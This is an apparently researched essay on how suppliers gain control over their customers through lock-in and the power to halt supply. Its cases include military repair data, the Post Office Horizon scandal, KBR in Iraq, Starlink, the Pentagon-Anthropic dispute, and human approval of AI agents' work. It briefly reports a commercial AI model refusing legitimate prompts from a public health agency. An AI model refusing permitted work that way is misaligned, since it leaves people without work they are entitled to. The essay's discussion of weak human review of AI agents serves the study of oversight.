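In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the economist Oliver Williamson traced this to asset specificity. An asset is specific if it loses most of its value outside one relationship. When the head teacher first looks for a company to build her timetable, several compete for the work. Over the next few years, the winner enters every room, bus time and part-time contract into its own software, and her staff learn to use it. Little of this would be useful with another company, so when the contract comes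 up for renewal, she in effect has only one bidder.

A contract that covered every eventuality would protect the head, but nobody can write one. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) argue that the owner of an asset holds the "residual control rights", meaning the right to decide on any use that the contract hasn't settled. If the company owns the software and the contract doesn't cover exporting the school's data, the company decides whether the head gets a usable copy and what she pays for it. She keeps the formal right to decide the timetable, but she may need the company's permission to have anyone else build it.

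### What lock-in is worth to the supplier

Suppose a rival would build the timetable for £7,000 a year. Switching would cost the school £10,000, and it needs timetables for another five years. Leaving would cost 5 × £7,000 + £10,000 = £45,000 over that period. Ignoring discounting, the head saves money by staying as long as the present company charges less than £9,000 a year.

Lock-in gives the company authority as well as profit. Instead of charging more, it could charge 70, like its rival, and make choices she doesn't want, such as refusing to put science in the mornings because its software handles double lessons badly. She will put up with this if avoiding it is worth less than 20 a year to her. The company can also combine the two, for example by charging 80 and making choices she would pay 10 a year to avoid.

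A supplier that is expensive to replace may find it easier to take authority than to raise its price. The price appears on an invoice and is usually fixed by the contract, which is much less likely to fix how the supplier does the work. A supplier that has promised not to raise its price can therefore still do the work in the way most convenient for itself.

The margin also changes over time. If the school moves exam entries and staff pay onto the same software, the switching cost might double to 200, which would double the company's margin to 40 a year under the same contract. A shorter remaining life raises the margin too. With two years left, a switching cost of 100 gives the company a margin of 50 a year, so a system that its owner plans to retire soon can be the hardest to move to another supplier.

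These figures are upper limits. The company doesn't know the head's switching cost exactly, and if it raises its price too far, it loses her. It may also want a good reputation with other schools. On the other hand, the rival's price of 70 is only attractive if she can trust the rival not to raise it once she has moved.

### Weapons their owners cannot repair

The US Department of Defense owns its weapons but often lacks the right to use the drawings and manuals needed to repair them. Contractors own much of this material, and the department's licences to use and share it are known as data rights. The department generally has unlimited rights if the government paid for development, and narrower ones if the contractor did. By law it also has unlimited rights to data needed for maintenance, but the law excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data", which maintenance often requires.

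The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined five weapon programmes already in service. Its *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) describes each as dependent on a single supplier for some of its maintenance.

| Programme | What the military lacked | What the contractor came to control | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18 fighter | Rights to data on radio-frequency cables | Who makes the cables and when repairs happen | Bought a full set of design data with the last aircraft |
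| F-35 fighter | Data for repairing corrosion | The pace of those repairs | Buys data bit by bit and pays for access to the contractor's systems |
| Littoral Combat Ship | Data, spare parts and special tools for the engines and other systems | The order in which ships get repaired | Contracts directly with component makers |
| Stryker armoured vehicle | Unlimited rights to data on the base vehicle | Technical support, under a five-year contract worth about $534 million | Obtained full data for a new gun system |
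| Virginia-class submarine | Rights to data on certain components | The repair schedule | Plans to keep scarce parts in stock |

Repairs to the Littoral Combat Ship are the clearest case of a decision changing hands. When a hydraulic motor in a ship's crane broke, a repair company was available, but it wouldn't finish the job unless the original manufacturer was present. The Navy waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick. Manufacturers also take repairs in the order they arrive, and the Navy can't move their work from one ship to another, even if an admiral badly needs a particular ship.

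The military's workarounds gained the most when it still had something to offer. The Army made data rights one of the criteria for choosing a contractor for Stryker's new gun, but it still couldn't get unlimited rights for the base vehicle. The Navy obtained its F/A-18 data while it was buying the final aircraft. In exchange, it had to give the contractor first refusal on work involving new parts or critical safety items, though it can give most other work to somebody else. The Littoral Combat Ship's maintainers said that contracting directly with component makers reduced delays, but the same companies still controlled the data.

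Poor records cause some of the lock-in. Using a tool that searches old contracts, the Air Force found that the government already had full rights to a troublesome part for the F-15 fighter. On the F/A-18, two officials check 5% of the documents in each delivery and return the whole delivery if they find an error. They have rejected 80% of deliveries because the contractor had marked documents with improper restrictions. A programme with nobody to make these checks could lose rights it had paid for. This is another way that losing in-house competence reduces the principal's control.

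GAO chose these programmes because they had known problems with data, so they can't show how common lock-in is. A separate department survey of more than 200 programmes found that half had gaps in their data or rights that obstructed competition or in-house repair. Most programmes that met such barriers couldn't remove them. The department was partly responsible, because for years it preferred to leave long-term maintenance to contractors and bought little data. It made each purchase deliberately, but probably no one intended to let manufacturers decide which ship to repair first.

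### The F-35

The F-35 is the most expensive of these programmes, and its readiness is getting worse. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time the aircraft could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. The share of time it could fly all of them fell from 38% to 25%.

The programme office pays Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, bonuses for meeting targets. From 2020 to 2023 the targets for full readiness were well below what the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps required. Officials explained the low targets by saying that the contractor "has a lot of leverage in negotiations". They also had to agree on one target for several services and foreign partners, and to sign the contract on time.

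The contract lets the two sides adjust the measured readiness for problems outside the contractor's control, such as delays caused by the military. In 19 of 39 assessments, the adjustment moved Lockheed Martin to a higher bonus level. The company received more than $55 million for full readiness, and GAO estimates that it would have received about $30 million without the adjustments. The adjustments seemed valid under the contract, which suggests that the government had agreed to terms that required it to pay for readiness it didn't get.

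In 2024 the programme office dropped the readiness bonus and lowered its target for the supply of parts from 82% to 77%. Officials said the bonus, which came to just over $3 million, was partly meant to keep the contractor engaged in talks about the next contract. The sum was small compared with the contract, which was worth about $1.6 billion, but the office can't have had much confidence in its alternatives if it was paying the contractor to keep negotiating.

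The decline has other causes besides lock-in. The programme office mainly blames years of spending too little on spare parts and repair depots, and in 2025 the military accepted new aircraft that weren't ready because their software was late. But lock-in has made recovery harder. In 2023 officials told GAO that slow negotiations with suppliers and the price of technical data had stopped many projects that would have let military mechanics do more of the work. The latest recovery plan needs $13.7 billion more than previously planned, and it still doesn't resolve access to the data.

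The government also has trouble keeping track of what it owns. The programme has about 26 million spare parts, worth $31 billion, at more than 700 sites. GAO's *F-35 Program*, published in November 2026, found the department's records of these parts inaccurate and incomplete. Some recent counts have relied on data from contractors. Before replacing Lockheed Martin as manager of the supply chain, the government would have to find out which parts it has.

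### The right to repair

Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reports prices and delays that General Bradford Gering, the second-ranking officer in the Marine Corps, gave the Senate in written answers in June 2026. Replacing a control panel in an amphibious vehicle costs $3,040.88 and takes about eight months, while a trained Marine with access to an original part could repair it in about four hours. An antenna mast from the manufacturer can cost $5,644.37 and take more than seven months to arrive, but the Marines designed a substitute that they can build in ten hours for $10.

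Gering was answering questions from Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is campaigning to change the law, so these are probably not typical repairs. The $10 presumably leaves out the time spent on design and testing. The mast also shows that a determined customer can sometimes do without the supplier. *Who Controls the Wrench*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar case in which the Army spent $3,000 to scan and print a prototype fin for a helicopter fuel tank instead of paying the vendor $14,000. Copying works best for simple parts. The Navy decided that copying the F/A-18's cables would cost too much, so its mechanics take them from grounded aircraft.

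Buying the missing data later can be very expensive. CSIS describes an Army helicopter programme that wanted to maintain its own rotor blades and was quoted $990 million for the data. A drone programme was quoted $2 billion. These were asking prices, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of them reflected design costs and how much reflected the lack of another seller.

Warren and Senator Tim Sheehy have tried to change the law through the annual defence policy bill. Roll Call's *Defense contractors fight back against NDAA repair language* (2025) explains that the Senate's 2025 version would have barred most contracts that didn't give the Pentagon the data needed to operate and maintain the equipment. Negotiators dropped the provision that December after contractors lobbied against it. The final act instead required the Pentagon to build a digital inventory of its technical data, according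 to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

The proposal returned in 2026. The House committee adopted it as part of a bill that passed by 44 votes to 12 (Breaking Defense, *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language*, 2026), and the Senate committee adopted a similar text. Both would give the government "government-purpose rights" by default, which would let it use the data itself and share it with other companies working for it. A contractor who wanted tighter limits would have to justify them. In October the two chambers had still not agreed on a final bill, and *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) still described the issue as contentious on 28 October.

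Industry's main objection is that companies will invest less in new designs if the government can give them to a competitor, which could do the repairs more cheaply because it never paid for the research. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) complains that contractors would need "clear and convincing evidence" to keep their restrictions. It points out that the department can already buy more rights, and it supports an independent mediator for disputes. Some intellectual property scholars disagree and think the provisions would protect patents and trade secrets, according to Robertson (2026) in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*.

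Grossman and Hart's theory partly supports industry's argument. In their model, people invest less when somebody else holds the residual control rights, because the other side can take part of the return. But this applies to the customer too. A Marine Corps that isn't allowed to open a control panel has little reason to train anybody to repair one. The theory therefore favours giving control to the side whose investment matters more, which is probably not the same side for a stealth coating as for an antenna mast.

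On its own, the proposed default would also do less than its supporters may hope. The Senate text quoted by Defense Daily applies to data "delivered under a contract", so a generous licence wouldn't help with drawings the Pentagon never ordered. CSIS adds that the military would need more skilled mechanics and a central place to store the data, which it doesn't have.

### The Post Office and Fujitsu

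Lock-in can also affect what a principal can know. The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu's subsidiary ICL, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible, and over the next 16 years British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on its figures. Many had done nothing wrong, and Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

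A subpostmaster could print reports for the branch but couldn't see the detailed audit records behind them. The Post Office had to ask Fujitsu to extract them, and the contract covered only a limited number of requests a year. Fujitsu also kept the log of known errors, and its support staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office denied for years that Fujitsu could do this, but the High Court's *Horizon Issues* judgment of December 2019 found that it could, and that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls.

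The Post Office also relied on Fujitsu to interpret the records. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution, and in 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that the engineer had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office decided whom to prosecute, but it relied mainly on the system's supplier to know whether the money was really missing.

This dependence doesn't excuse the Post Office. It could have asked for more records. It hired independent investigators, Second Sight, in 2012, but ended their work in 2015 after they had criticised both Horizon and the prosecutions. The Post Office seems to have had two separate problems, in that it couldn't get some evidence and rejected other evidence that was unwelcome.

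The Fujitsu contract is better evidence of lock-in. In the mid-2010s the Post Office planned to replace part of Horizon with a system from IBM, but gave up. It later abandoned an attempt to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud. It then planned to build its own replacement and stop using Horizon by 2025, but the project ran late and it extended Fujitsu's contract again. By then the court's judgment was several years old and the system's faults were well known. But thousands of branches still needed to open each morning, and it made little sense to move an old system to another company shortly before retiring it.

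### How locked in are users of AI agents?

AI suppliers seem to have much less of a hold on their customers than Fujitsu did. Most language models take instructions in ordinary language and return text, so a programmer can often replace one with another by changing a few lines of code. Several companies offer models of similar ability. Customers can also run open-weight models themselves or use a service that sends each request to the cheapest model. If models are interchangeable, a supplier that raises its price or imposes unwelcome choices will quickly lose business.

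Market data from 2025 partly support this view. The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% and that Anthropic had overtaken it. Andreessen Horowitz (2025), another investor, surveyed 100 technology executives for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier.

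But customers didn't move existing work very often. In Menlo's survey, only 11% had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Those who stayed may have been content, or they may have been locked in. The executives in the other survey said switching was becoming harder as they gave AI agents jobs with many steps, because they had tuned their instructions and safeguards to one model and changing one step could disrupt the others. Perhaps companies were giving new work to new suppliers and leaving old work where it was, which would explain how market shares could move so fast when so few customers switched.

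Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI. The surveys are also more than a year old, and AI agents now do longer and more complicated work. Neither survey measured the cost of switching, which matters most here.

An organisation that changes supplier can easily move the written instructions and past conversations it has built up around its AI agents, because they are text. Connections to other software have also become more portable since the main AI companies adopted a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Unwritten knowledge, such as why staff adjusted an instruction, is harder to move. A customer who has paid to fine-tune a supplier's closed model can usually keep the training examples but not the resulting model. The new agent will also behave differently in ways that only testing can reveal. In Park's business dilemmas, GPT-5 mini gave way to pressure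 much more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, so a company that switched between them could have ended up with a different policy even if it kept the same instructions.

Suppose the switching cost of 100 in the earlier example consists of 40 for rebuilding connections, 30 for transferring context and 30 for testing. AI suppliers often retire their models, and a customer then has to test the replacement even if it stays with the same supplier. Leaving at that point costs only 70 more than staying, so the supplier's margin falls from 20 a year to 14. Makers of armoured vehicles don't give their customers this regular chance to leave. If a common standard also cuts the connection cost to 10, the AI supplier's margin falls to 8. AI agents can also do some of the work of moving, since they are good at rewriting the code that connects two systems.

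All this assumes that the customer controls the AI agent layer and rents only the model. Many organisations will instead buy a finished service, such as an agent that handles insurance claims. The vendor can then switch models easily, but the insurer is tied to the vendor, which holds the insurer's claims history, its rules for exceptions and the record of what the agent did. Competition between model makers would therefore help the vendor more than the insurer. If the insurer also had to ask the vendor why the agent had refused a claim, it would be in much the same position as the Post Office.

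The view that lock-in is weak is therefore most convincing for organisations that keep their own instructions, records and test cases, and least convincing for those that buy the whole service. Even for the first group, a cheap switch may change little, because rival models can give the same advice, as Park's two commercial models did when nobody put them under pressure. If nobody on the staff can do the work any more, a choice of four AI suppliers brings a good price, but the organisation still needs one of them.

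## The power to stop essential supplies

A supplier's power to stop an essential supply depends on how much harm a halt would do before anyone could replace the supplier. Unlike lock-in, this power can exist even over a customer who could switch cheaply. For example, a customer with four AI suppliers to choose from can replace one of them within months, but she would have no immediate replacement if her present supplier stopped work this afternoon.

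Suppose the head teacher's timetable company runs its software online, and staff and pupils look up their rooms on it every morning. A rival could take over in six weeks and would charge only £2,000 to set up, so the head is hardly locked in. But each week without a timetable would cost the school £5,000 in supply teachers and lost lessons. On the Friday before term, the company asks for an extra £4,000 and mentions that the service might otherwise stop. Leaving aside the set-up fee, refusing will cost her on average

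p × c × t

where p is the chance that the company carries out its threat, c is the weekly cost of a halt and t is the number of weeks until a replacement is working. If p is 20%, refusing costs £6,000 on average, so she pays. If she had a backup that could take over in two weeks, refusing would cost only £2,000 and she would take the risk.

The company can probably do this only once, because she will spend the autumn moving to the rival. It has a reason not to carry out the threat, since it would lose her, and this gives her a reason to doubt that it will. But when a halt could kill people, even a small chance of one may be enough to make a customer give in.

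### Feeding the army in Iraq

The US Army was in this position in 2004. Its Logistics Civil Augmentation Program (LOGCAP) hires companies to support troops in wartime. In December 2001 the Army awarded the third LOGCAP contract to a single company, KBR. KBR and its subcontractors came to provide most of the food, water, fuel and shelter for American forces in Iraq. By late December 2008 the Army had paid $28.4 billion under the contract, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on Review of Army Decision Not to Withhold Funds* (2010).

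KBR often began a job before it had agreed a price with the Army, because the troops couldn't wait. Federal rules then required the Army to hold back 15% of the costs billed for certain subcontracts until the two sides had settled the terms. Holding back the money protected the government from overpaying and gave KBR a reason to hand over proper cost figures. In June 2004, 31 jobs were still unsettled, several of them past the usual 180-day limit.

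In February 2004 the Army discovered that it had never withheld any money from KBR. The general in charge postponed enforcement for 30 days in March, and two 60-day postponements followed. The contract file attributes the delay to changes in the Army's own requirements, but the Inspector General concluded that enforcement would probably have begun in March if KBR had not argued so hard against it. KBR warned that it would pass the shortfall on to its subcontractors, which could severely disrupt support for the troops. Two officials testified that a KBR representative had also threatened to sue them personally.

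By August the requirements had stopped changing, and the contracting officer decided to apply the rule. When she gave KBR a draft letter on 16 August, its representatives told her that the decision "would get turned around". A new commanding general reversed it the next day, when he telephoned and told her to wait until KBR had estimated the effect on battlefield operations. He had no authority to do this, because the rule left no room for discretion. He later said that he didn't remember the call, but that her notes of it sounded like things he would say.

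The Army asked for an official exemption in October 2004 and received it in February 2005. In its request, the Army repeated KBR's estimate that enforcement would have an impact of about $60 million a month, which nobody in the Army seems to have checked. According to an earlier internal memorandum, KBR could afford to carry on. The Army also did not mention that KBR's parent company had guaranteed the work, and the official who approved the exemption didn't know about the guarantee.

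Pentagon rules required a contingency plan for essential services, and the Army had none. Its lawyers had suggested formally ordering KBR to remove any obstacles to its performance, or dealing directly with the subcontractors, who did most of the work. The Army claimed in its request that it had examined alternatives, but the Inspector General found no evidence of this. The Army Materiel Command replied that no other contractor could have mobilised 19,000 workers at short notice. It also said that LOGCAP was itself the contingency plan, an argument the Inspector General called "alarming".

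The point about the 19,000 workers is more persuasive, but it also describes how authority had drifted. The Army had intended LOGCAP to supplement its own support services. Once KBR was providing almost all of that support, commanders no longer felt able to enforce a rule that they could have applied with little difficulty in 2001.

Charles Smith, the civilian who managed the contract until August 2004, thought KBR was bluffing. In *Rewarding Failure*, Smith told a committee of Senate Democrats that the company would have lost all its military business if it had stopped work. He was probably right that KBR was unlikely to stop. But a general who enforced the rule would have protected only some public money for a few months, and would have taken the blame if soldiers had gone without meals. The Inspector General accepted that the general seemed to have acted out of concern for the troops.

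Smith believed that dependence also affected how the Army judged KBR's work. The boards that decided KBR's bonuses first met in February 2005 and awarded 82% of the available money. Most of the criteria concerned business systems and cost control, yet the government didn't approve KBR's purchasing, accounting and estimating systems until 2007. Smith had left by then and had reason to resent the Army, so his impression that the boards were working towards a predetermined result is weaker evidence than the figures.

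Smith learned within hours of the general's call that he was losing his post. In September the contracting officer received 12 days' notice to deploy to Southwest Asia, instead of the 60 that civilians normally got, and she eventually moved to another division. The Inspector General criticised how managers had handled both reassignments but found insufficient evidence that the payment dispute had caused them. Managers had considered moving Smith at least 45 days earlier, and the general had offered his job to somebody else on 30 July. Both officials had also disagreed with their superiors about other parts of the programme.

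### Starlink and Ukraine's counter-offensive

A supplier to Ukraine's military reportedly went further than KBR's warning and cut off service. Ukrainian troops relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to communicate, fly drones and direct artillery. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukraine was retaking territory there. According to its sources, at least 100 terminals lost coverage and an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav stalled. Ukraine later took the town.

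SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't say which parts were wrong. The account of the order relies on unnamed sources, so it isn't an established fact. The reported order also differs from a better-known episode in which Musk refused to provide coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian ships. That refusal may have frustrated a plan, but it didn't take service away from troops who were already using it in battle. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but he corrected this after Musk said that it had never been on.

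The Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in 2023, which put the service on a firmer legal basis but didn't provide another network. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, then promised never to do so. In early 2026, SpaceX worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to limit service there to registered terminals, which cut off Russian troops who had been using Starlink without permission. The change helped Ukraine this time, but it again showed how quickly SpaceX could affect the fighting.

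### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over limits on the military use of Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The military's terms were looser than those for commercial customers, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

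Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He and President Trump said such decisions belong to the president and his appointees, not to unelected executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and claimed only the right to decide which uses his company would sell its model for. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

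On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company as either dangerous or indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The military would phase out Claude over six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Amodei that they were very close to a deal.

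The Pentagon said it feared that Claude could suddenly stop working. Its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also worried that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, although Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

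Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic could do what Michael feared. Once a version of Claude is running on military systems, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The two restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, though she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

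The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered a longer period in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 25 September, it upheld a parallel exclusion by two votes to one under a different and broader law. The majority reasoned, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones indefinitely. Under this law, it didn't matter whether the company's intentions were good.

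Control over future versions is real but takes months to have an effect, so it is closer to lock-in than to the power KBR had. The judges were also concerned that Claude might behave unpredictably even if nobody interfered with it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them calling it "a fundamental black box". But the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this way than other AI models, so unpredictability can't explain why the government excluded only Anthropic. The government's lawyer mainly argued at the May hearing that the Pentagon could not trust the company and might face "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

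Lin's ruling removed one designation, but the appeals ruling left the other in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

The government could also cut off some of Anthropic's business. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Ukraine had no comparable power over SpaceX.

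### When a refusal counts as drift

Because the principal doesn't choose drift, it matters when the supplier announced the limit. A customer who could have bought elsewhere but signs a contract that rules out certain uses has accepted the limit. The two restrictions on Claude were in the military's terms from the start, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they applied. Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from. On these facts, Anthropic's refusal wasn't drift, because the Pentagon, not Anthropic, wanted to change the terms.

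KBR, by contrast, resisted a term already in its contract when the Army had come to depend on the company. If Reuters is right, the Starlink restriction is an even clearer case, because Ukrainian troops discovered the limit when their terminals stopped working.

A limit set in advance can still cause problems later. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supports the Pentagon's side, but the argument has some merit, because somebody has to decide whether a new intelligence programme counts as "mass surveillance". An officer who isn't sure may abandon a permitted operation.

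Exceptions can make this worse. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception. That would let the supplier decide individual cases while an operation was under way, even though allowing exceptions sounds more generous than a flat ban. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

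Advance notice also protects the customer only while another supplier sells the product without the limit. If every capable developer prohibited the same use, the Pentagon would have to build its own model or do without, however early it was told. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned of the opposite danger, that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". If suppliers are penalised for stating their limits openly, they might stop disclosing them, and customers would then find out at a worse time.

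Whether a company should limit what an elected government does with its product is a separate question, because a restriction can be unwise or undemocratic without being an example of drift.

### Who could stop an AI agent

In an AI agent layer, the power to cause a halt depends on who runs the model.

| Source of the halt | What would stop | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Requests that the model refuses | At once |
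| A developer that supplies the model but doesn't run it | New versions and technical help | At the next upgrade |
| The host whose computers run the model | All work that uses it | At once |
| The vendor of a finished service | All work, and perhaps access to records | At once |

Anthropic supplied Claude to the military but didn't run it, so Michael's fear of a halt in the middle of an operation applies more to a host than to Anthropic. SpaceX is like a host because Starlink terminals don't work without its satellites. A business that uses a model through the developer's own service depends on one company as both developer and host. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would end both kinds of dependence, although the model might still refuse some requests.

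A model can interrupt work without anybody deciding that it should. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. The refusals gave nobody bargaining power because they weren't tied to any demand. But a model's refusals can affect every office on the same day, while some staff usually keep working during a strike.

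How quickly federal agencies dropped Claude after Trump's order roughly indicated how much they depended on it. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately and the Treasury had removed it within a week, while the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department told staff to work out what depended on Claude. The agencies that stopped within days probably weren't yet using it for work that couldn't wait.

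A halt in supply would do more damage if AI agents did the work themselves. An insurer whose staff lose a writing assistant works more slowly, but one that loses the agents handling all its claims may have to stop processing them. It could often connect another model within a day, though, far faster than the Army could have found 19,000 workers. If a halt costs the insurer £50,000 a day, replacing the model within a day would limit the loss to £50,000, but 20 days of testing would raise it to £1 million. The insurer could skip the tests, but an unfamiliar model would then be deciding real claims.

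## Approval without independent judgement

An insurer that uses AI agents to process claims may still require an employee to approve every payment. Suppose the agents propose 400 payments a day, and an employee needs three minutes to read a file and form her own view of it. Reviewing every file properly would take 20 hours. One reviewer working an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each file. She could give 160 files the full three minutes and approve the other 240 unread, but the log would record 400 human approvals either way.

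Two and a half reviewers could do the job properly. But if the agents' output doubles, the number of reviewers has to double, and the insurer loses part of what it hoped to save. It may find it easier to keep requiring a signature but let reviewers spend less time on each one.

People often blame empty approvals on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The term covers several problems that need different solutions. The simplest problem is lack of time, which more staff or fewer files will fix.

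A reviewer with plenty of time may still trust the system too much on a particular file, even if she knows the system's average accuracy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains how this can happen by comparing an AI to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which is dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance across is on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Users similarly meet an AI's weak spots more often than a simple average suggests, and they usually can't see where those spots are.

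Even a reviewer who has the time and knows the risks may have no reason to make the effort. If one proposal in 100 overpays by £1,000, a reliable check saves the insurer £10 on average, which justifies paying her for the three minutes it takes. But if missed errors have no consequences for her and her manager judges her by how many files she finishes, the check only slows her down. Unlike Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, who approves because she can't do better, this reviewer could do better but would gain nothing from it.

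The approval log looks the same whether reviewers lack the time, the knowledge or the incentive to catch the agents' errors. The insurer could find out which they lack by giving some reviewers more time, showing others where the agents usually go wrong, and paying a third group for the errors they catch.

### Checking less and overruling too much

Some of the best evidence on how people work with AI comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, by the economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky. They asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Participants saw an estimate by GPT-4o, a 2024 AI model, of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for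 each correct answer.

People spent about 40% less time checking a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI rated it at 50%. They didn't simply copy the AI, though checking less looks like the beginning of rubber-stamping. Whenever the AI put the probability below 33% or above 69%, copying it would have made them right more often. They overruled it too much, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out for themselves. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true.

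People were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure. When its estimate was 50%, following it would have been no better than tossing a coin, but people got 62% of the statements right. The researchers therefore predicted that the best arrangement would let the AI decide when it was confident and leave the rest to people, and they tested this on a new group of participants.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
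|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the work between the AI and people did better than having people review everything. Showing people the AI's estimates for their share made almost no difference. The economists also calculated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, people would keep a far smaller share of the statements, and dividing the work would be only negligibly more accurate than using the AI alone.

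This is a strong argument against making people approve everything in this kind of work. But the experiment counted all errors equally and used an AI that had already been calibrated against known answers. An insurer may care more about one fraudulent payment of £500,000 than about 100 small mistakes, and may have no reliable record of which past claims were genuine.

Other studies have found people doing worse than the AI that advises them. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), participants checking facts with an AI's help were right 66% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI. A 2023 study found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). A reviewer who often overrules the AI has some real authority, but her changes may make the decisions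 worse.

The radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's, an error that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls "correlation neglect". Suppose a doctor and an AI each read 90% of scans correctly, and half the scans show disease. If their mistakes are independent, they will be right about 99% of the time when they agree. If they make the same mistakes because they are looking at the same blurred image, they will still be right only 90% of the time when they agree. Similarly, when a reviewer reads only the AI agent's own summary of a claim, her agreement adds little to what the agent already said.

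Public officials don't always defer to algorithms either. Experiments in the Netherlands showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. The participants showed no automation bias, and neither did 1,345 civil servants in a further round. That round took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary.

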